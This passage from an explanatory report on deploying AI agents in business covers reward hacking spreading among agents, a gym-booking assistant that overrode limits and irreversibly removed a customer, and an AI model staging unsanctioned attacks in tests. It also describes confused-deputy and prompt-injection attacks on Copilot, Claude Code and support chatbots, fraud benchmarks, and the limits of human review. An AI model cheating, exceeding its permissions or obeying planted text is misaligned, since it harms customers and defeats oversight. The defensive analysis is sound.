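An agent's behaviour also depends on the other agents around it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, tested six leading models in experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of these agents, 94% cheated when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. A company whose agents read one another's case notes could have the same problem, and testing each agent alone would not reveal it.

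### The gym booking

In August 2026, ABC News reported an Australian case in which an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) treated the incident as specification gaming because the assistant did what its user asked in a way the user had not approved.

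This agent was a customer's personal assistant, not a task-specific agent working for the gym. The user presumably gave it a loosely defined errand, whereas a company can write detailed rules for its agent and choose its tools. The case still matters to businesses because the gym set the booking limit and its own system evidently failed to enforce it. Customers may send their own agents, so a company needs access rules in its services even if its own agents behave perfectly. ASD advises online services to scan their software for weaknesses and authenticate users properly. It advises people who use agents to give them only low-risk tasks and to review and approve what they do.

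*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. A language model classified 43% of them as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and 7% as unauthorised access. The reports are unverified and come from sites popular with programmers. The collection doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong, so it can't show how often agents misbehave.

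### Better models or tighter limits?

One reading of these results is that better models are solving the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. The leading models in OffTopicEval and ToolPrivBench also had low failure rates, so general-purpose models do not inevitably fail in these ways. On this view, a company mainly needs to choose a good model and keep it up to date.

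The evidence is stronger for the other reading, that differences between models make external limits necessary. A company may change models to save money, and the cheaper one may behave much worse, as happened with the two Claude models in OffTopicEval. Newer models do not always behave better. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models in cyber tests with some of its safeguards turned off. A model that rarely takes unauthorised actions in one setting can take them more often when a tool fails or another agent cheats.

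Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases a month and 500 of them offer a tempting shortcut. If it takes the shortcut as often as GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in Gray Swan's test, the company will have four bad cases a month. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, it will have 314. The choice of model matters, but if the shortcut uses a broad tool that the job doesn't require, the company can prevent all of these cases by removing that tool, whichever model it uses.

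The choice of model matters most where the company can't remove access the agent doesn't need. For instance, an agent that works through a browser can open anything its login allows, even if the job needs only one form. The company then depends on the model to stay within the job, and should test whether it does so when it gets timeouts and error messages as well as when everything works.

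## How can an agent cause harm using only the tools it is allowed?

An agent can do harm within its permissions when the software around it fails to check who is making a request, which lets an outsider use the agent's access. This is an ordinary failure of access management, and a better model does little to prevent it. Planted text or a dishonest caller can also mislead the model into misusing its tools. Access rules cannot prevent that mistake, but they limit the damage.

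### The confused deputy

In a confused deputy attack, a person with little access exploits a program's greater access without breaking into the program or stealing its password.

Many website chatbots can email customers a copy of their chat from the company's support mailbox. Security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire found that some did not properly check who was asking, and he got them to send other people what were in effect phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). The emails came from the company's real address, so a recipient who checked the sender would have seen nothing wrong. De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 in rewards for finding flaws in support chatbots, according to Heaton's *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (2026).

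Every access check can pass in a case like this. The mail system confirms that the chatbot's account may send email, but nothing checks whether the stranger in the chat may send this message to this recipient. The company could prevent this by sending transcripts only to the address on file for a signed-in customer.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give the example of an agent that installs software updates and has permission to change any file on a company's devices. An employee from outside the IT group asks it to install an update and clear the firewall logs. The agent's permission covers both tasks, so it deletes the logs, even though the employee has no right to delete them.

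### Two scenarios from six cyber security agencies

That example comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six agencies from five countries published in May 2026. The Australian agency's co-authors were the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They divide the risks into five categories:

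| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for example because software checks permissions only at start-up |
| Behaviour | The agent takes a harmful shortcut, misreads its task or follows an attacker's instructions |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents, tools and outside components |
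| Accountability | Nobody can work out which component or decision caused an action |

The categories overlap. The agencies list the update agent under behaviour, but excessive access and the lack of a check on the employee made the deletion possible.

Their procurement scenario, also invented, shows the risk of giving an agent too much access. A company has an agent handle purchase approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's full access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made every call.

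The attack was possible because one agent had been given access to everything. The agencies recommend using separate agents for separate functions, strictly limiting what passes between them, and issuing credentials only when a high-impact action needs them. If the minor tool had served only an agent that writes to suppliers, the attacker could have sent misleading messages but not approved a payment.

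Least privilege has a limit here, because the company cannot remove the agent's power to approve purchases when that is part of its job. The company would still need to cap the amounts or have a person approve large purchases. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would seem to rule out this job.

The support-ticket scenario illustrates design and configuration risks. An agent sorts tickets and looks up account information. The company adds another firm's scheduling component without properly reviewing its access, and grants broad permissions at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on earlier authorisation decisions, so the attacker can use account-management functions. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

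The main mistake was to check permission once and reuse the answer. A fresh check on each request could have stopped the account changes, but only if it considered the customer and the task, because a check on the agent's identity alone would have passed every time. Separating the support agent's systems from billing would have kept the attacker away from refunds even if the permission checks had failed.

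Both attackers get in through a compromised piece of ordinary software. A more careful model might flag some of the odd requests in the procurement scenario, but it could not fix the permissions.

### A stolen key: Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is a chat agent for websites, sold by the sales software company Salesloft. The internet security company Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors get in touch, and connected it to the Salesforce system that holds Cloudflare's support cases. The connection used an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one program use another without a person logging in.

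Attackers stole tokens of this kind from Salesloft and used them to log in to its customers' systems. Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of its own case:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The attacker logs in with the stolen credential |
| 13–16 August | The attacker studies how the support system is organised and counts its cases |
| 17 August | The attacker copies the text of the support cases in just over three minutes |
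| 20 August | Salesloft cuts Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support requests. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 keys to its own services and replaced them all. It found no suspicious activity involving those keys.

Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the wider campaign did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The attackers also used tokens from Drift's email connection to open a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). Salesloft later confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and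 June, according to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

The model played no part in the theft. The attackers did not need to manipulate the chat agent, and a simple contact form with the same connection would have exposed the same records. A company can therefore lose data through an agent's credentials even when the agent works as intended.

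A chat agent that passes on visitors' questions has little need to export every support case. After the theft, Cloudflare advised giving outside software the minimum access, restricting the internet addresses that can use a credential, and watching for large exports. An address restriction would probably have stopped the logins, because the token alone would not have been enough. Cloudflare also began replacing the secrets for its outside connections every week, so that a stolen one is useful for less time.

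### A missing check: Instagram, 2026

In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant that could "resolve account issues from start to finish", including password resets, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Attackers used it to take over Instagram accounts. The campaign ran for nearly seven weeks, according to The Decoder, and its targets included a dormant Obama White House account.

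Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the incident to a bug. A locked-out user could ask the assistant to have a reset link emailed. The system should have checked that the email address belonged to the account, but the bug, which was in a separate part of the code, prevented this check, so the system sent links to addresses with no connection to the account. Meta says the AI tool itself "worked properly".

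Outside reports put more emphasis on the chatbot. Krebs on Security (2026) describes instructions that circulated online for tricking it, and reports that the chatbot would add a new email address to an existing account during a normal reset. Both versions can be true, because the chatbot did what the requester asked and the code that should have refused the request did not. The chatbot was a confused deputy, because it could start a reset for accounts that the requester had no right to enter.

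Meta's distinction doesn't help the account owners, but it points to the right repair, an access rule that compares the two email addresses. Meta disabled the tool the day it discovered the problem and promised to fix the check before relaunching it.

Meta said 20,225 accounts were potentially affected, SecurityWeek reports. The company considers this an upper limit because the real owners may have made some of the password resets. The figure includes only accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Where that protection was on, an attacker who had reset the password still could not get into the account, because the second check did not depend on the support tool.

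### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, a model mistakes planted text for instructions. This works because the model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text in the same input. The planted text might be in an email, a web page or an invoice. The attacker needs no account with the company and may never talk to the agent.

Developers cannot simply train a model to ignore every instruction in what it reads, because agents need some of those instructions. For example, an agent learns to use a tool from the tool's documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues also describe an agent that is asked to summarise a software issue, finds that the issue depends on another one, and usefully summarises both. Whether such a change of plan is harmful depends on where the new instruction came from and how far it departs from the original task. Current agents cannot reliably tell where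 an instruction came from.

The researchers compare this with web browsers, which run code from strangers every time they open a page. Browsers are reasonably safe because they confine each page's code and restrict the data it can reach. Agents have no equally dependable way to separate their owner's instructions from a stranger's.

Prompt injection is most dangerous when one agent reads outside material, holds private data, and can send messages or change records:

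| The agent has | What planted text could do |
|---|---|
| Outside material only | Distort the agent's answers |
| Outside material and private data | Mislead the employee who reads the answers |
| Outside material and the ability to act | Cause unwanted messages or changes, without exposing private data |
| Private data and the ability to act | Nothing, because an outsider has nowhere to plant it |
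| All three | Send private data to the attacker, or use it to make harmful changes |

The invoice agent has all three to some degree, since it reads suppliers' invoices, can see orders and prices, and can schedule payments. Text hidden in an invoice might get the model to skip the three-way match and pay for goods that never arrived. The agent could pay only the account on file for a known supplier, so a stranger would gain little and a dishonest supplier would be easy to trace. If the company added a tool that could email anyone, hidden text might also get the agent to send out other suppliers' prices. Reading the prices and sending the email would both be permitted calls.

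Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, had access to its user's email. An attacker could send the user a message with hidden instructions. If the user then asked for a summary, Copilot searched for private information and put it in an innocent-looking link, which sent the information to the attacker when clicked. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it allowed one apparently harmless network command without approval. An attacker could plant text that made the agent use this command to send out secrets.

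Christodorescu and colleagues analysed 11 such attacks on real products. In every one, information or instructions moved between places that the system should have kept apart. They identify a breach of least privilege in only six, so cutting unnecessary permissions would not have stopped all the attacks.

Newer models have not eliminated the problem. Constantin reported in *AI agent security* (July 2026) that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days through the same underlying flaw. The security vendor PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test based on business tasks, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are also building tools for such attacks. The research shows that the attacks are possible but doesn't measure how often they harm companies.

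### What can a company do about planted instructions?

Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions, and companies can filter what it reads. Both make attacks less likely to succeed, but an attacker can keep trying. In the Progent tests described earlier, 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 when it had no extra protection. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker who made ten would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

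Other defences assume that the model will sometimes fail. The simplest is to break up the dangerous combination. A company could have one agent read incoming emails and fill in a fixed form with an order number and a quantity, and a second agent act on the form without seeing the email. Text planted in an email could still cause the first agent to enter a wrong number, but the form would have no free-text field that could carry instructions to the second.

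Researchers have built more flexible versions of this idea. In CaMeL, the agent writes its plan as a program, and ordinary security software can analyse where each piece of data will go. FIDES labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and enforces rules about those labels at each step. For the invoice agent, a rule might bar any message influenced by one supplier's text from including another supplier's prices.

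Such rules can also block legitimate work. A support agent must read a customer's email and reply with private details of their order, so a rule against combining outside text, private data and a reply would stop it doing its job. The rule needs to let the agent send each customer's data only to that customer. This is fairly easy for a narrow job with well-organised records, but much harder for a general assistant that works across a whole mailbox.

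A company can also ask a person to approve sensitive actions. Christodorescu and colleagues advise against asking users to confirm every page an agent visits, because they may lack the expertise or patience to judge each one. The researchers think provable protection may be impossible as long as it depends on the model.

### Callers who lie

A fraudster can also mislead an agent by talking to it. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, August 2026) tests banking agents against such callers, using the same simulated bank as τ-Banking. The agent has 17 tools, including ones to verify a caller, change contact details, reset a PIN and transfer money. A second model plays the fraudster and changes tactics when an attempt fails.

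The researchers wrote 150 attacks and reported results on 107 of them. Ninety cover ten types of fraud, and the other 17 are longer attacks in which an early event makes a later request unsafe. For instance, a customer may normally move money between two accounts they own. But if the customer has already admitted that the money is another company's payroll, the agent should refuse the transfer, even though it would still pass a check on account ownership.

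| Model | Attacks handled safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (550B) | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49.5% | 50.5% |

An agent could fail even if the fraudster got no money, because it also had to recognise the warning sign and, if it escalated the case, give the right reason. For example, it could fail if it refused a transfer but misinformed the human colleague. However, the only grader was a small language model that read the transcript, and Pai and Xian warn that it can pass a run in which the agent took an unsafe action.

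The type of fraud made a large difference. Combining the four models gives these results:

| Type of attack | Handled safely |
|---|---|
| Card fraud | 30 of 36 |
| Attempts to extract private data | 28 of 36 |
| Planted instructions | 27 of 36 |
| Payments by a customer whom a scammer has deceived | 14 of 36 |
| Longer attacks | 25 of 68 |
| Moving stolen money through an account | 5 of 36 |

The agents did worst where the caller could be a genuine customer using their own account. Identity checks and access rules help little there, because the customer is normally entitled to move the money. The agent has to refuse based on the reason for the transfer, and recognizing that reason depends on how well the model understands the conversation. These are failures of the model, although a bank could still limit the loss by capping or delaying transfers.

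In those runs, the search tool returned the relevant policy documents where Pai and Xian had identified them. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the policy itself, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. Pai and Xian attribute the drop to poor searching, but they had matched only 21 of the 107 attacks to specific documents and ran each attack once, so part of the drop may have another cause. The results are also weak evidence about the strongest agents, because two of the four models are fast, cheap versions of Gemini and the other two are free to download.

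FraudBench doesn't measure how much an agent's caution hurts honest customers. All 107 cases are attacks, so an agent that refused everybody and reported fraud each time might score very well. Pai and Xian acknowledge this and plan to add matching cases with legitimate customers. The PolicyGuide comparison described earlier gives some idea of how much honest customers could be affected, since one set of fixed checks halved the success rate on permitted airline requests.

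Because most callers are honest, even a small rise in the rate of wrong refusals can affect many people. Suppose a bank's agent takes 10,000 calls a month, 20 of them from fraudsters, and stops 12 of the frauds. A stricter version stops 16 but also turns away 2% of honest callers, or about 200 people. That is 50 wrong refusals for each additional fraud stopped. This might be worthwhile for large transfers, where a customer could lose their savings to fraud and an honest caller can wait for an employee to check. It would be much harder to justify for replacing a worn-out card.

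## Which actions need human review, and how well does review work?

An action needs human review when the loss a review would probably prevent is larger than the cost of the review. By that test, a company should usually send only a small share of its agent's actions to a person, mainly those that are large, unusual or hard to undo. Reviewers miss many errors, and they tend to do worse when nearly everything they see is routine.

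### Approval, monitoring, later review and escalation

| Type of oversight | What it can prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The wrong action itself | Staff time and a delay on every action, right or wrong |
| Live monitoring with a stop control | Further damage after somebody notices a problem | Constant attention, mostly to runs that go well |
| Later review | Repeats of an error, and the loss itself if the company can still undo the action | Staff time, but no delay |
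| Escalation | Errors in cases where the agent recognises that it is unsure | Staff time on the cases it passes on, including needless ones |

Human approval suits work that can wait. An invoice can usually wait a few hours, but a customer asking about a refund in a chat expects a prompt answer. For tasks with dozens of steps, a person can approve the whole plan at the start. Anthropic offers this option in its coding agent, Claude Code, because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. Approving a plan doesn't protect against an agent that later departs from it.

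Live monitoring works poorly for fast agents. The invoice agent would schedule a payment before a clerk had read the invoice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents can outpace the people monitoring them. A person can still watch totals, such as refunds per hour, and stop the agent when they rise suddenly. If a fault makes a support agent grant 100 wrong $40 refunds an hour, the business loses $4,000 every hour until somebody stops the agent.

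Later review is more useful the longer an action stays reversible. The company can cancel the invoice agent's payments only until the bank sends the money, so holding them for a few hours is an easy way to give reviewers more time to catch mistakes.

Escalation adds little work if the agent escalates only when necessary, but an agent won't escalate a mistake it is confident about. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. The second was presumably better at identifying its own doubtful cases. A company choosing between two agents should test this ability as well as their accuracy.

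### When is a review worth its cost?

Suppose an action has a chance *p* of being wrong, and a wrong action costs the company *L*. A review costs *c* and catches an error with probability *q*. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the company pays *c* and still loses (1 − *q*)*pL* on average, because the reviewer misses some errors. Review is cheaper when

*c* + (1 − *q*)*pL* < *pL*

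which simplifies to

*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) develops a similar rule for deciding which readings of invoices and bank statements a person should check.

Suppose the invoice agent handles 2,000 invoices a day. A clerk who costs $40 an hour takes three minutes to check an invoice, so *c* is $2. The clerk catches 70% of errors. Software marks 200 invoices as risky, for example because the supplier is new or the amount is unusually high. Ten of these (5%) are wrong, at an average loss of $700 each. Ten of the other 1,800 are also wrong, at an average loss of $100 each.

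| | 200 risky invoices | 1,800 others |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoices | 10 | 10 |
| Loss without review | $7,000 | $1,000 |
| Loss that review prevents | $4,900 | $700 |
| Cost of review | $400 | $3,600 |
| Net result of review | $4,500 gain | $2,900 loss |

On average, a review prevents $24.50 of loss on a risky invoice but only 39 cents on any other invoice. The company should review the risky invoices and let the agent pay the rest without approval. It will still lose $3,100 a day, including $2,100 from errors that the clerks miss in the risky invoices.

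Much of the gain comes from sorting the invoices. Of all 2,000 invoices, 1% are wrong, and each error loses $400 on average, so a $2 review prevents an average of $2.80 in losses. A company that applied the rule to this average would review every invoice and gain only $1,600 a day.

### What does the rule leave out?

The rule treats a small chance of a huge loss the same as a large chance of a small one. Suppose one in a million of the ordinary invoices leads to a loss of $1 million. This adds $1 to the expected loss on each invoice and 70 cents to the value of reviewing it, so a review would still be worth less than $2. But at 1,800 invoices per working day, such a loss would occur about once every two years, and it could bankrupt a small company. An access rule that caps payments would protect against it more cheaply than reviewing every invoice.

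*L* also covers only the company's own loss. If an insurer's agent wrongly refuses to approve a treatment, the insurer may save money while the patient waits. A company that wants its rule to protect other people has to add their losses to *L*. The law may also require a human decision regardless of the result (see the section on legal responsibility).

The rule compares approval before an action with no review at all, but a company can also review actions afterwards. If it can undo an action, later review may prevent most of the same loss without delaying anything. Later review of an irreversible action only helps with future cases, so approval is most valuable for irreversible actions, even when reversible ones have the same expected loss.

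Errors can also spread. An agent that saves a wrong price in a supplier's record may accept every later invoice at that price. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with the expected cost per action when a share *a* of actions goes unreviewed:

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

Here *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* measures how strongly errors spread. If errors don't spread (*β* = 0), the company should review every action when *h* exceeds the review cost *c*, and none otherwise. If they do spread, total cost may be lowest when only some actions go unreviewed, in which case their share is (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*). In one example, the harm per action is about a third of the review cost, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. A company that only compared *h* with *c* would have reviewed none. The formula assumes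 that reviewers catch every error, and a company would find *β* hard to estimate.

Reviewers can also make correct work worse. Lonkar recommends counting how often they change a correct result, as well as how often they catch or miss an error. If a clerk wrongly holds up 1% of correct invoices and each delay costs $20, reviewing the 1,800 ordinary invoices would cost a further $358 a day.

### How large a sample does later review need?

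To use the rule, a company needs an estimate of *p* for the actions nobody reviews. It can get one by checking a random sample. The chance that *n* checks include no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of finding at least one requires

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Error rate | Checks needed | Cost at $2 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $598 |
| 10 in 1,800 | 538 | $1,076 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $5,990 |

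These numbers are correct only if the checker recognises every error in the sample. At a 1% error rate, a clerk who recognises 70% of errors would need 427 checks instead of 299.

A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the agent makes none, a point Lonkar also derives formally. After 299 clean checks, the company can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. At 1,800 invoices a day, up to 18 payments a day could still be wrong.

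Sampling prevents few losses directly, but it gives early warning when the error rate rises. If a clerk checks 90 of the 1,800 ordinary invoices each day, the sample will contain a wrong one about every other day, and the agent will pay nearly all the other wrong invoices. If a new version of the model raised the error rate to 5%, the first day's sample would contain four or five wrong invoices on average. Random checks are much less useful against a fraudster who submits a single false invoice, which has only a 5% chance of being in the sample. The company needs targeted checks for that, such as approval for new suppliers.

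### How much human involvement do agents get?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of what agents did, whereas the survey of agent builders described earlier relied on what teams reported. The company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build software on its models, and Claude classified each call from its context.

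| What the tool calls appeared to involve | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval | 80% |
| A human in the loop in some way | 73% |
| An irreversible action, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper limit on human involvement because Claude sometimes identified involvement where there was none, partly because a record can contain a person's words when nobody is directing the agent. The figure also doesn't measure how many actions a person approved. For example, a customer chatting with a support agent might count as a human in the loop, although the customer isn't supervising the agent for the company.

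Irreversible calls are a small share of the sample but number about 8,000. Humans were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls for highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

For a closer look at supervision, Anthropic studied sessions in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

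Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Many interruptions had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

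The agent also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Of all its stops, 35% were to offer a choice of approaches and 11% were to get approval before acting. However, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

The study has several other limits:

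- It covers one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026.
- Anthropic could analyse API calls only one at a time, so it couldn't detect harm that came from a series of harmless-looking calls.
- It couldn't always distinguish real work from tests, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the result later.
- Tasks with many tool calls count for more than short ones.
- Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and customer service, finance and sales for only a few percent each.

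The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* draws too strong a conclusion from the last figure. A coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls and a refund only two, so a field's share of calls can differ greatly from its share of tasks. Still, the small share makes the study weak evidence about invoice and support agents. The proportion of their actions that are irreversible could be much higher than 0.8%, since sending money and writing to customers are central to their jobs.

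### What does a 93% approval rate show?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, a figure Parkinson and colleagues attribute to one vendor. The article introduces a setting in which a model instead of the user checks the agent's riskier actions. It mentions the 93% in passing and doesn't give the number of users, the period, or the share of prompts that involved dangerous actions.

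An approval rate alone doesn't show whether users review an agent's requests carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and a user should refuse 70 of them. A careful user refuses exactly those 70 and approves 93%. A user who refuses 70 at random also approves 93%, but stops only about five of the bad requests.

By August 2026 the approval rate for prompts was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans. This suggests that they pay more attention to plans, though they would probably reject more plans than prompts even if they read every prompt carefully, because a plan involves taste as well as safety. Both approval rates exclude actions that never produced a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

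Other research gives better reasons to doubt that approval means agreement. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a company should be wary of giving an agent automatic permission just because staff have always approved its requests. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of users wrote their own permission rules. These users had personally approved 133 of the 148 actions in which their agents went too far.

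Some approval prompts also give the reviewer too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt might name a script without showing what it would do. A clerk asked to approve "refund, order 8841" also has too little information to judge the request.

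### How many errors do reviewers catch?

People tend to rely too much on automated systems and discount information that contradicts them, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of it in aviation, monitoring work and medical diagnosis. The bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable for the result.

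Anthropic tested how well people review an agent's actions, using 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt was replaced with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands (the next section covers checking by a second agent). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

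The testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than employees. Anthropic also published the results to support making the automated check its default. But the fall during a session fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests closely after approving many of them.

Reviewers do better when they examine finished work, though they still miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

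In 65 of the 71 tasks, these participants did something beyond running the supplied tests, but their checks were often too general, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, a clerk might confirm that an invoice's total adds up without checking it against the delivery record.

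Seeing a failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second group had six people, so this result is tentative.

These catch rates can replace the assumed 70% in the invoice example:

| Share of errors caught | Basis | Net result of reviewing the 200 risky invoices |
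|---|---|---|
| 70% | Assumed above | $4,500 gain |
| 39% | Dissanayake and colleagues | About $2,360 gain |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers | $552 gain |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | $50 loss |

Both experiments involved programming, and a clerk with the order, delivery record and invoice side by side may do much better. The table still shows that even a review that misses most errors can be worthwhile if the errors are common and expensive, and that fatigue alone could make the same review a waste of money.

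### Can more review make an agent less safe?

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. The requests were 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Of the dangerous actions, 57% got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when software sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64% of actions.

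Both figures are high partly because the software was poor at judging these cases. The result also follows from the assumed fatigue, so it shows what could happen, not how real people behave. But it exposes a flaw in the simple review rule, which treats *q* as fixed. Adding 1,800 ordinary invoices to a clerk's queue may lower the chance of catching errors in the 200 risky ones, so the true cost of reviewing the ordinary ones could exceed $2 each. An attacker could exploit this by sending many harmless requests before a harmful one.

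A company can estimate *q*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, by planting known errors among real cases, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. If clerks catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% range of about 56% to 81%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the estimate will be misleading. The same framework recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company should slow the agent down, pause less important work or add staff.

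Showing reviewers how they did on planted errors might also improve their work. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28% of hidden defects before seeing their results and 51% afterward, though some of the gain may have come from practice.

Better displays have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people with a detailed list of the agent's steps still missed small but important errors. For example, ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve,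 and they were more confident when they missed an error.

Showing reviewers the consequence of an action is a more promising approach. In the user study from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), reviewers who saw the consequence approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster than those who saw a log with the same evidence, though the sample was too small to confirm the difference in approvals. For the invoice agent, the approval prompt might read "Pays $6,000, including $600 for four chairs that the warehouse has not received" instead of "Schedule payment: $6,000".

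### How do experienced developers oversee agents?

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. The developers set limits in advance, planned tasks with the agent, and reviewed the results. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

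*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents during a run, because checking the output alone doesn't reliably catch errors. The experiments above support the claim that output checks are unreliable, but the interviews suggest that supervising a run is hard in practice, even for skilled people who know how agents fail.

The developers also took shortcuts in later review. Several treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or accepted code because it passed its tests. Some skimmed the changes for anything odd. They trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject, which is a sign of automation bias. One had released a feature in the programming language Go and told the researchers, "I did not know Go a month ago."

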